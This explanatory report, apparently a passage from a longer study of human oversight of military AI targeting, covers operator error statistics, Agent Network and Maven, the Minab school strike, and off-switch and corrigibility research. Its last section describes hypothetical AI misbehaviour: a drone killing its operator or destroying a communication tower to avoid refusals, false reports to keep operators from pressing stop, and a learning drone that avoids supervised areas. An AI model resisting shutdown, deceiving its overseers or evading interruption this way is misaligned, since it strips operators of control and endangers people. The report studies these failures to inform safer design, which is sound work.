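| No human review | 20 | 0 |
| Every proposal answered in time | 8 | 49 |
| 100 unanswered, veto mode | about 9 | about 44 |
| 100 unanswered, approval mode | about 7 | about 142 |

Of the 100 unanswered proposals, on average 2 are wrong and 98 are sound, and approval mode blocks them all. This is worthwhile only if taking a wrong action is more than 49 times as bad as missing a sound one. That is more plausible for a strike in a town than for a ship's defence against missiles.

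Even an operator who answers everything raises the total number of mistakes from 20 to 57. Judged by accuracy alone, the machine would do better without supervision. Research on civilian systems has found the same effect. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks and in cases where the AI was already better than the people. When the AI was not better, the combination did better than either alone.

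This is a serious objection to adding a human reviewer by default, but it depends on counting all mistakes equally. In the example, the operator prevents 12 wrong actions but loses 49 sound ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong action is more than about four times as bad as a lost sound one. Few commanders would dispute that a wrong strike near civilians is that much worse. Review becomes less worthwhile as the software improves. If only 2 of the 1,000 proposals were wrong and the operator's habits stayed the same, the operator would prevent about one wrong action and still lose 50 sound ones. It would then make more sense to refer only the doubtful or dangerous proposals to a person.

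### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Limiting the number of weapons or tracks per operator has the best support, because operators performed worse under high workload in the experiments, but the right limit is harder to establish. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report estimates of 12 Tomahawks, eight loitering munitions and five armed drones per operator. The Tomahawk estimate assumes that the missiles fly and navigate by themselves, and the loitering munition estimate assumes automation that did not yet exist. The drone estimate applies to attacks on air defences, and operators could handle fewer when more was happening, so a limit based on average workload would be too high at the busiest times.

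Overloaded operators also need a way to reduce their workload. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one participant coped by concentrating on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to control all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. These are only two people, but their results suggest that operators would benefit from a single command that sends a chosen drone to a safe holding area, where they could deliberately neglect it without harm.

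Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to show operators the machine's reasons and uncertainty. Olson and Sarter attribute the pilots' errors partly to poor feedback from the automation, so a display that pointed out every change, including unrequested ones, should help. But Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. The same research supports designs that get users to check the advice for themselves. For a proposed strike, this means showing the original image and the age of the information before any confidence score. Cummings and Mitchell found that participants misjudged forecasts whose uncertainty was hidden, but they did not test a version that displayed it.

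Asking for the operator's own judgment before showing the machine's advice is sensible, but there is surprisingly little direct evidence that it helps. Every participant in the aircraft survey gave an answer before seeing the advice, and some still followed wrong advice they could have checked. Since nobody saw the advice first, the experiment cannot show whether the order helped. Asking first does create a record of how often the machine changes people's minds and whether the change is for the better. However, a captain with 9 to 15 seconds does not have time for this extra step.

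The evidence for a forced delay is only indirect. The 757 pilots performed worse under time pressure, so extra seconds should help some operators. But the veto group had up to 30 seconds before each shot and still let drones destroy cancelled targets. A delay would probably work better if the screen showed what had changed since the operator last looked, for instance by marking the target as cancelled.

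Inserting known test errors compensates for the rarity of real ones. Adding 30 test errors to the 1,000 proposals in the example would raise the share of wrong ones from 2% to nearly 5%. Lyell and Coiera's finding about varying accuracy suggests that this could keep operators alert, but it is not a test of the method. More suspicious operators could also reject more sound proposals. If the operator began to reject 80% of wrong proposals and 20% of sound ones, they would catch 4 more real errors but block 147 more sound actions. Reviewing the test errors would also take seven and a half minutes at 15 seconds each, and the software would have to guarantee that approving one could never fire a weapon. Test errors should therefore be used in training and quiet periods rather than during an attack.

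Training probably helps, though the comparison with the cadets does not prove it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand a system's capabilities and limits. It also warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. A qualification test for a weapon operator should therefore use the real console at full workload. It should record how many wrong proposals the operator stops in time and also how many sound ones they reject, because an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score on the first measure alone.

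## Approving targets proposed by AI: the Pentagon's Agent Network

A qualification test can measure how many wrong proposals an operator stops only if the operator can find the errors from the console. At a military headquarters, software may search thousands of images, pick out possible targets, rank them and suggest a weapon before an officer sees anything. The Pentagon announced such a system, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. It builds on the Maven Smart System, which US forces used heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February.

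Agent Network consists of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. They continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The main contractors are Lumbra and Palantir, the data-analysis company behind Maven. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will involve military decision-making and "predictive targeting", with people in supervisory roles. Predictive targeting could mean forecasting where a missile launcher will drive next or, much more contentiously, predicting who will become a threat, for example.

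The Pentagon promises that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. This amounts to approval mode, but the announcement does not specify who approves an option, how many approvals a strike needs, how long an option stays open or what happens if nobody responds. Presumably no strike follows without a response, though the option might expire, stay on the list or go to another officer. The word "select" is also ambiguous, because software that shows a commander ten sites out of 5,000 has selected them in the ordinary sense, even if a person decides which to attack.

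Some people who know the technology doubt that the Pentagon can supervise it. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues that AI agents can be given tasks that need more computation than their language models can perform. This is not the most worrying limit for targeting, because an agent can hand a difficult calculation to ordinary software, and a simple wrong label can be enough to kill people. Many Pentagon offices are starting to deploy agents, and an intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network admitted that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge.

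### From a yellow box to a strike order

More is known about Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a map-based program that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version used by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition software finds a possible target and draws a yellow box round it. The Pentagon's public demonstrations show what happens next.

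| Step | What the software does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Finds and labels a possible target | Confirm or reject the label |
| Nominate | Moves the detection into a targeting workflow | Choose which detections to pursue |
| Match | Ranks the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Choose a different weapon |
| Order | Lets the user order the strike from the same screen | Give the order or withhold it |
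| Watch | Shows the effects on live video | Judge the result |

The second step takes very little effort. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes a demonstration in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer moved a detection into the workflow with "left click, right click, left click". The software can also do much of the analysis. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites newspaper reports that Maven suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, with coordinates and priorities, and that it recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

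Some of these checkpoints can also merge. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of Palantir's software can be automated so that an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved the target on a phone or tablet. If the software also chooses the weapon, one tap covers three decisions, and an officer who accepts the target but wants a smaller bomb has to refuse the whole proposal.

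The public descriptions do not make clear which checkpoints are required. Analysts can validate labels, but a detection that nobody has validated may still become a target. It is also unclear whether a rejected target can return to the list the next day, and whether the approving officer can see which evidence the software left out. CSIS mentions watching a strike's effects but does not mention a command to call off the strike after it has been ordered. Whether a strike can be called off at that stage probably depends on the weapon and its crew.

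Maven's speed alone doesn't prove that people approve targets carelessly. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. In earlier exercises, an Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven performed as well as one with more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts had reviewed all 1,000 targets in Iran, they could have spent about 14 minutes on each, and 200 people could have spent nearly two and a half hours. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets before the war. Judging the reviews would require knowing how many people looked at each target and for how long.

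Faster software could improve those reviews. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Maven project, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. With the time they save, they could examine each target more carefully or produce more targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says militaries deploy such systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. After a month of war, 13,000 targets had been struck.

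There is little public evidence that Maven has made strikes safer for civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looked at its early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm increased when the US introduced it, although this doesn't show that the software was the cause.

### Whether the last approval comes too late

Witnesses raised these concerns in Washington on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a bad recommendation and step in before it did harm. She cited Ukraine, where AI has cut the time taken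 for some decisions from hours to minutes. In many cases, she said, the person who makes the final decision lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the system.

A longer deadline solves only one of these problems. Suppose an agent has 12 pieces of evidence about a building and displays the four it rates as most relevant. All four suggest a barracks, but one of the other eight is a recent photograph of a playground. An officer who studies the screen for an hour will still approve the strike. The agent may also set the deadline. If it estimates that a missile launcher will leave in six minutes, the officer may skip a check that takes ten, even if the launcher stays for an hour.

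Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, uses this to argue against any use of agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to combine battlefield data or manage a battle. These agents direct sensors and decide when to consult a person on their own initiative. They also interpret reports and orders, divide a commander's goal into smaller ones, and remember past events in ways that change later decisions. For example, an agent that remembers tree shade altering a vehicle's colour might accept a less certain identification the next time. Even if engineers write a rule for when an agent must consult a person, a language model may have to interpret that rule.

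The final strike can therefore be in approval mode while the earlier steps run with full autonomy. If the operator doesn't respond, the attack doesn't go ahead, but the agent keeps choosing evidence and discarding possibilities in the earlier steps without waiting for approval.

Davidovic compares the approving officer to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the charge, but an innocent person ends up in court because of what the police officer omitted. Davidovic argues that human judgment counts only if it helps explain the outcome. She calls a final sign-off "little more than window-dressing" when AI agents have chosen the data.

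Annett and Giordano start from the same worry in their proposal for "synthesized" command and control. Oktenli's warning about individually permissible steps, in his Modern War Institute article, also applies here, because an officer who sees only the last step may find nothing wrong with it.

Davidovic argues convincingly about missing evidence but goes too far in dismissing the final approval. The test concerns what explains the strikes that happened, but a good checkpoint is most useful when it prevents one. An officer who stops two bad strikes out of 100 has done something important, even if the software's choice of data explains the other 98. People also filtered evidence for commanders long before AI. The 2,000 staff in Iraq must have left out a great deal, although a commander could ask them why.

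Davidovic acknowledges that it is also unclear how widely militaries use the kind of agents she describes. Maven includes language models, until now Anthropic's Claude, which can find patterns in thousands of detections. It is not public whether these models also select which evidence a commander sees.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The school was next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Reporters from Drop Site News found at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according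 to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported 165 dead soon after the attack, and a separate UN letter in July cited information that at least 168 people had died.

Responsibility for the strike is much clearer than AI's part in it. NPR has confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible. The UN mission also attributed the attack to the United States and found that two cruise missiles had hit the school. President Trump at one point blamed Iran but offered no evidence.

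No official finding on AI's role is public. The main account comes from Bloomberg, whose sources were involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and that Maven then recommended it, among other sites, for attack. Some Central Command staff trusted these recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the investigators concluded that flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike.

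This account is detailed and plausible, but its sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October. That day David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. His assessment is consistent with Bloomberg's account, which does not claim that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. Nobody has publicly established who approved the target, what was on that person's screen or how long they spent on it.

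If Bloomberg's sources are right, the mistake began with a record that nobody had corrected. Staff without Maven could have copied the same label onto a target list. The software may have made the error more dangerous by speeding it through the process and making it look checked. The Patriot crew's IFF check in 2003 gave the same false reassurance. A civilian-harm specialist with a recent image might have noticed the school.

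### Moving the decision earlier

People can set their intentions and limits before the mission instead of relying on the final approval. *Meaningful Human Command* argues that the idea of "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. Its model is mission command, in which commanders explain what they want to achieve and how much risk they accept, and subordinates decide how to do it. The commanders' four tasks are to establish the intent, assign roles, set rules and constraints, and monitor progress. Annett and Giordano's built-in constraints are a software version of this approach.

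Such constraints can govern decisions made long before the final approval. A commander could require that no building enter the target list unless an image less than seven days old confirms its use. The software would apply this rule to all 5,000 candidate sites, including those no officer will look at.

Mission command depends on trust and shared understanding between people, and *Meaningful Human Command* gives machines a mixed rating on several of its principles. Davidovic's argument applies here too. If a commander tells an agent to "reduce missile launches", the agent might reasonably look for launchers, then for the depots that supply them, and then for the drivers' homes. Each step serves the order, but the commander may have intended only the first. Davidovic recommends guardrails that a language model does not interpret. A limit on the age of an image is a good candidate, because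 ordinary code can compare two dates.

A second approach assigns moral decisions to particular members of the team, as with the survey drone that leaves them to its human partner. In a targeting cell, software could count vehicles and measure distances, while people would judge whether a building is still military and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. But if software decides which cases need that judgment, a wrong label can keep a case from the person who would have corrected it. For example, a site wrongly recorded as an IRGC facility would look routine. It would be safer to require a civilian-harm review for every target in a built-up area, whatever its label.

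In the third approach, an agent could only propose a strike, and a separate system would release the weapon only after a person had authorised that particular strike, much as in Oktenli's design. This guards against a faulty or deceived agent but offers little protection against an officer who approves everything. The one-tap system that Palantir described to Janes would give that officer very few chances to reconsider.

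### Why a late checkpoint is still needed

Limits set in advance cannot cover every change. A building may be an empty barracks when the commander approves the list at 8 a.m. and full of displaced families by 9.30. The seven-day rule would still allow the strike. Programmers could add a rule to stop if civilians appear, but someone or something would still have to recheck the building and be able to act on the result. Mission command includes monitoring for this reason, so even its supporters need a way to intervene after planning ends.

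A late checkpoint answers Davidovic's objection only if it brings in evidence that the original proposal lacked. A second officer who approves the target on the same four pieces of evidence adds little. A new image, a different source or a specialist from outside the targeting cell could reveal a mistake. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope software will do part of this work by comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps and referring anomalies to a person. This could catch a school on a military target list if the public map shows the school.

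Fresh checks may add only modest work. If each took five minutes, 1,000 targets would need about 83 hours, which seven people could cover by each working one 12-hour shift. They would also need recent images, and in a large opening attack there may not be enough drones and satellites to supply them. Fixed sites that have been on a list for years should take priority, because their records have had the most time to go out of date and a short delay usually does little harm. Delay matters more for a mobile launcher, which may leave before anyone can take another picture.

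Operators may have another chance to intervene after launch. The US Navy fired Tomahawks at the start of the war, and controllers can redirect those missiles in flight. But a controller who believes that the target is a military base has no reason to redirect the missile. Someone would have to look at the site again during the flight and reach the controller in time.

### Measuring whether oversight works

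The Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing" of Agent Network. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined what keeping such a promise would require. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions that are less reliable for AI agents. Testers assume, for instance, that they can set bounds on what a system might do, that it will behave the same way next week, that tests of its parts predict how the whole will behave, and that people can supervise it.

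The researchers identified ten claims about agents that tests might support, but none about how well people supervise them. Evidence on supervision requires experiments with people, which their review did not cover. It also requires a stable measure of the agent's performance, because nobody can judge whether operators trust a system too much without knowing how often it is right. If an agent is right 95% of the time in June and 80% in September, an officer who accepts 95% of its proposals in both months may be trusting it about the right amount in June but is trusting it too much in September.

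They conclude that human oversight "cannot be assumed from the mere presence of an operator". They say a convincing case for a system needs a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them. For Agent Network, the claim might be that commanders stay in charge of every decision, and the evidence might be a log showing that an officer approved each of 1,000 strikes. But the log would look the same whether the officer had checked every target or none, so there is no argument connecting it to the claim.

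A useful test would plant two kinds of error in a series of realistic proposals. Suppose 30 errors are visible on the officer's screen and another 30 can be found only by opening a source that the agent left out. If officers catch 27 of the first kind and 3 of the second, their overall score is 50%, even though they missed 27 of the 30 errors that required opening a source. The testers should report the two results separately, along with the time officers spent on each proposal and how often they opened the original sources.

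The test results would also need an expiry date, because an agent that remembers past missions is no longer quite the system that testers examined, even if nobody has updated it. Richard and colleagues therefore treat fielding an agent as a decision that the military has to keep renewing. Maven faces a more abrupt change. After the dispute with Anthropic, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, according to CSIS. Palantir claims that its software works with many language models, but a replacement would need new tests, and officers who have learned when to distrust one model's suggestions would need new training.

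## Whether a machine has reason to accept interruption: the off-switch game

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that attacked its operator. Robinson and Bridgewater quote his account of a simulated test in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. The drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a person made the final decision on each attack. When the operator refused an attack, the drone earned no points, so "it killed the operator". The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the orders to stop.

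The test never took place. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reports that Hamilton later said he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment, though he maintained that the outcome was plausible. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) adds that the thought experiment came from outside the military. The story is not evidence of how real drones behave, but it illustrates a real problem.

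Suppose a drone's software assigns 10 points to each target it destroys and nothing to anything else. If the operator approves 70% of attacks, the drone averages 7 points per target, but it would average 10 if nobody could refuse. That higher score is enough for the software to favour getting rid of the operator, even if it has no fear of being switched off. In this section, a machine has a "reason" to do something if its software scores that option above the others.

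Which options score well depends on what the drone does when it receives no reply. In veto mode, cutting the link raises the drone's average from 7 points to 10. In approval mode, it lowers the average from 7 to 0, because no approval can arrive. Hamilton's story therefore makes sense only if the drone attacked by default. However, approval mode gives the same software a reason to steer the operator toward approval, for example by showing the most persuasive image instead of the most accurate one.

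### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the machine a different goal. It tries to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person.
- It can switch itself off.
- It can propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the machine off.

Let *U* be the value of the action to the person, with switching off worth 0. The machine doesn't know *U*, but it estimates how likely each possible value is. If it acts, it expects E[*U*], the average of those values weighted by their likelihood. The best it can do without asking is therefore max(E[*U*], 0).

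A perfect judge allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so a proposal is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. The value of deferring to that judge is the difference:

*V* = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

*V* can't be negative. In every possible case, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[*U*] and 0. It is above zero whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

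For example, suppose an attack is worth +10 with probability 0.7, because the target is a missile launcher, and −20 with probability 0.3, because it is a civilian lorry. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If a perfect judge decides, the attack goes ahead only against the launcher, and the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The machine gains 6 by asking, so by its own scoring it should keep the off switch working.

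The result depends on the person stopping bad attacks more often than good ones. If lightning disabled the machine half the time, whatever the target, waiting would yield only half of 1. Enemy jamming has much the same effect, since it blocks good and bad attacks alike. A machine that cannot distinguish an operator's stop order from a lost link has less reason to keep the link open.

### A judge who makes mistakes

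Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whatever the target. The machine destroys the launcher only when the person is right, and hits the lorry when the person is wrong:

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*

Asking the operator is better than acting at once if 7 − 13*e* is greater than 1, which means the operator's error rate *e* must be below 6/13, or about 46%. An operator who is right only 55% of the time is therefore still worth asking. But the limit on *e* falls quickly as the machine becomes more confident.

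| Machine's estimate that the attack is good | Value of acting at once | Value with a perfect judge | Deferring is better if the judge errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |

Real operators can easily fail to meet the lower limits. The hypothetical operator from the section on experiments let 40% of wrong proposals through and rejected 5% of sound ones. Deferring to that operator would raise the value from 1 to 4.25 in the top row, but only from 8.5 to about 8.6 in the middle row. In the bottom row, the machine would do better to act by itself.

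Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes not defer to a person. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. Their model assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. This assumption may be too optimistic for war, where the most serious decisions are often the most rushed.

"The Off-Switch Game" concludes that designers should make machines suitably uncertain about what people want. In the paper's simulations, making a machine more uncertain than the evidence justified strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. A drone that was uncertain about everything would also send its operator questions constantly.

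### Adding the power to redirect

In the original game, the person can only allow an action or stop it. If the person can also redirect the machine to another target worth 6, a perfect judge confirms the attack when the target is a launcher and redirects it when the target is a lorry. This raises the expected value from 7 to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8.

How much the machine gains by asking depends on who knows about the alternative. If only the operator knows, asking is worth 8.8 to the machine and acting alone is worth 1, a gain of 7.8. If the machine also knows, it could attack the second target without asking and be sure of 6, so the gain falls to 2.8. An operator with an independent source of information therefore gives the machine more reason to wait than one who sees only the machine's own list of options.

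### Where the game breaks down in combat

The game leaves out the time the operator takes to answer. Suppose the launcher or lorry might drive away before the answer comes, making the attack worth 0. If the operator always judges correctly and the machine is 70% sure, waiting is better unless the chance of losing the target exceeds 86%. If the machine is 95% sure, acting at once is better when that chance exceeds about 10.5%. A machine that scored its options this way would bypass its operator most readily when it was confident and short of time, as a ship's air-defence software would be during a missile attack.

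Deception undermines the assumption that the operator's mistakes are random. An operator might err 10% of the time in tests but 60% of the time against enemy decoys designed to fool people. Deferring would then be worth 7 − 13 × 0.6 = −0.8, which is worse than acting alone, provided the decoys don't fool the machine too. An enemy who can forge stop orders does even more damage, because a stop order is then no longer evidence of what the operator wants.

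Combat also involves several commanders, whereas the game has only one person. An operator may value an attack at +10, while the commander of a unit beside the target values it at −20. Someone must decide whose value counts before the machine can apply the formula. A machine that could choose whom to ask might also send each proposal to the officer most likely to approve it. Letting any of the commanders stop an attack, but only a designated one approve it, would prevent this.

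The most serious failure is a machine that is wrongly sure of its goal. Suppose a good attack is worth 10 and a bad one −20, and the operator misjudges 20% of attacks of either kind. The machine puts the chance of a good attack at 95% when it is really 70%. It calculates that deferring to the operator is worth 7.4 and acting is worth 8.5, so it acts. At the true 70%, deferring would have been worth 4.4 and acting only 1. The machine's overconfidence, which the operator was there to correct, leads it to bypass the operator.

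A designer can avoid this by not letting the machine make the comparison. If the software cannot release a weapon without approval, its confidence doesn't matter. The game still helps to show which machines would have an incentive to get around that restriction.

### Learning to avoid the operator

A machine can also learn to avoid interruption without calculating anything about its operator. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and gradually favours those that earn the most reward. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to switch it off and carry it in. These interruptions cut the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

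They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, interruptions don't affect what it learns to do. It should come to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on how the software estimates the value of its next situation. Two standard methods add the following to the reward it has just received:

- Q-learning: *γ* × the value of the best action available next
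- Sarsa: *γ* × the value of the action it actually takes next

Here *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When an operator interrupts, the machine takes the action forced on it, so Sarsa includes the interruption in its estimate but Q-learning does not.

A drone might train in a simulator with two search areas. In the north, each attack earns 10 points, but an operator makes the drone turn away half the time, for 0 points. In the south, nobody is watching and each attack earns 6. If *γ* is close to 1, Q-learning values a target in the north at about 10, because attacking is the best action there. Sarsa values it at about 5, the average with the interruptions included. The Sarsa drone therefore learns to search in the south, away from its operator, although nobody programmed it to avoid supervision.

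Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a small change. After an interruption, their "Safe Sarsa" updates its estimate using an action the software would have chosen, not the one the operator imposed. They also prove that an idealised agent that learns to act well in any predictable environment a computer could simulate can be safely interruptible. They leave open whether this is possible for every learning method, and say it is in doubt for policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly.

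The proofs require that a press of the button sometimes have no effect early in training, so that the machine keeps exploring. This would be unacceptable in a live weapon. On one schedule in the proofs, the chance that a press works is 1 − *c*/log *t* after *t* steps, where *c* is a constant of at most 1. With *c* = 1 and natural logarithms, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller *c* would reduce the failures but also leave less room to explore. This kind of training should be done in a simulator, and the fielded machine should obey every stop.

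Safe interruptibility and the off-switch game also treat a stop order differently. In the game, the order is evidence that the action was bad. A safely interruptible agent does not learn from the order, because Orseau and Armstrong assume that its designers have already given it the right rewards. This works when the operator stops an attack for a reason unrelated to its merits, such as to let an airliner pass. But if the operator stops the drone because it has mistaken a bus for a launcher, the drone should learn from the correction, and a separate process would have to teach it.

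### The shutdown problem

A more capable machine might be able to disable its off switch or persuade people not to use it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ask whether designers could give such a machine a scoring rule that makes it "corrigible", meaning that it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. The machine should shut down when someone presses the switch, without trying to prevent or cause the press. When nobody has pressed the switch, it should do its normal job. Any new machines or software it builds should obey the switch too.

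The obvious solution is to award points for shutting down on command, but the number is hard to get right. Suppose finishing a mission is worth 10, shutting down on command is worth *c*, and the chance of a press is 50%. For a cost of 1 point if the mission continues, the machine can reassure its operators with a false report and cut the chance to 10%. It compares these two values:

- Honest: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *c*
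- False report: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × *c*

The false report scores higher if *c* is below 7.75. If the machine can instead alarm its operators for the same deduction and raise the chance of a press to 90%, that scores higher when *c* is above 10.25. Between these values neither trick raises the score, but if the deduction for a trick falls to 0.1 point, the safe range shrinks to between about 9.8 and 10.0. The mission's value also changes over time, so a fixed reward that was safe at take-off may not be safe an hour later.

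Soares and colleagues therefore examine a rule that continually adjusts the shutdown reward so that the machine's expected score is the same whether or not someone presses the button. The machine then shuts down when told to and has no reason to make even a slight effort to prevent a press. But it also has no reason to make even a slight effort to keep the button working. For example, a lead drone that wrote instructions for ten others would not spend an extra second making sure they obeyed a stop order.

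The adjusted rule can also reward the machine for arranging its own shutdown after bad luck. In their example, a machine gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, an average of 5. It could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the machine receives the same 10 under the rule when the arm presses the button. A drone without such an arm might get the same result by alarming people into switching it off whenever its mission went badly.

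Penalties for particular kinds of misbehaviour don't solve the problem either. In the second half of Hamilton's story, the software loses points for killing the operator, so it attacks the communications tower instead, which the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues consider it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", since a clever enough machine might find a way round the restriction. A year before the off-switch game, they also doubted that uncertainty about the goal would be enough. A machine told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

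This objection identifies the main limit of the off-switch game. The machine defers because it is unsure of an action's value, but it may be sure of the rule it uses to estimate that value, and the rule can be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a related point, which is that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information in their model. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

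### Later replies and a separate stop

Later work has relaxed some of the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves it for any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. This generality helps designers because an operator's mistakes and a machine's uncertainty are unlikely to follow the simple curves of the original model. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers players who do not see everything. This is closer to combat, where an operator who reasons perfectly may still stop a good attack because the drone's camera shows something that the operator's console does not.

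*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes a machine whose goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would press its own off button and do no further harm. Soares and colleagues had objected that such a machine might threaten people to make them press the button. Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious, but it is hard to dismiss in a weapon, since an armed machine has an unusually effective way to alarm its operators.

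More recently, researchers have reported experiments in which some AI systems interfered with attempts to shut them down, though in artificial settings rather than in weapons.

Most weapons in this report have software far too simple to plan against an operator. Soares and colleagues say it is straightforward to make a less capable system shut down at the press of a button. For such systems, engineers can rely on a separate shutdown mechanism. Steve Wright, an aerospace engineer quoted in the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, says aircraft designers always include a second, conventionally programmed computer that can "pull the plug" when the first does something strange.

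In an armed drone, Oktenli's separate authority check could do this. If the check were on board and the targeting software could not alter it, destroying the communication tower would leave the drone unable to fire.
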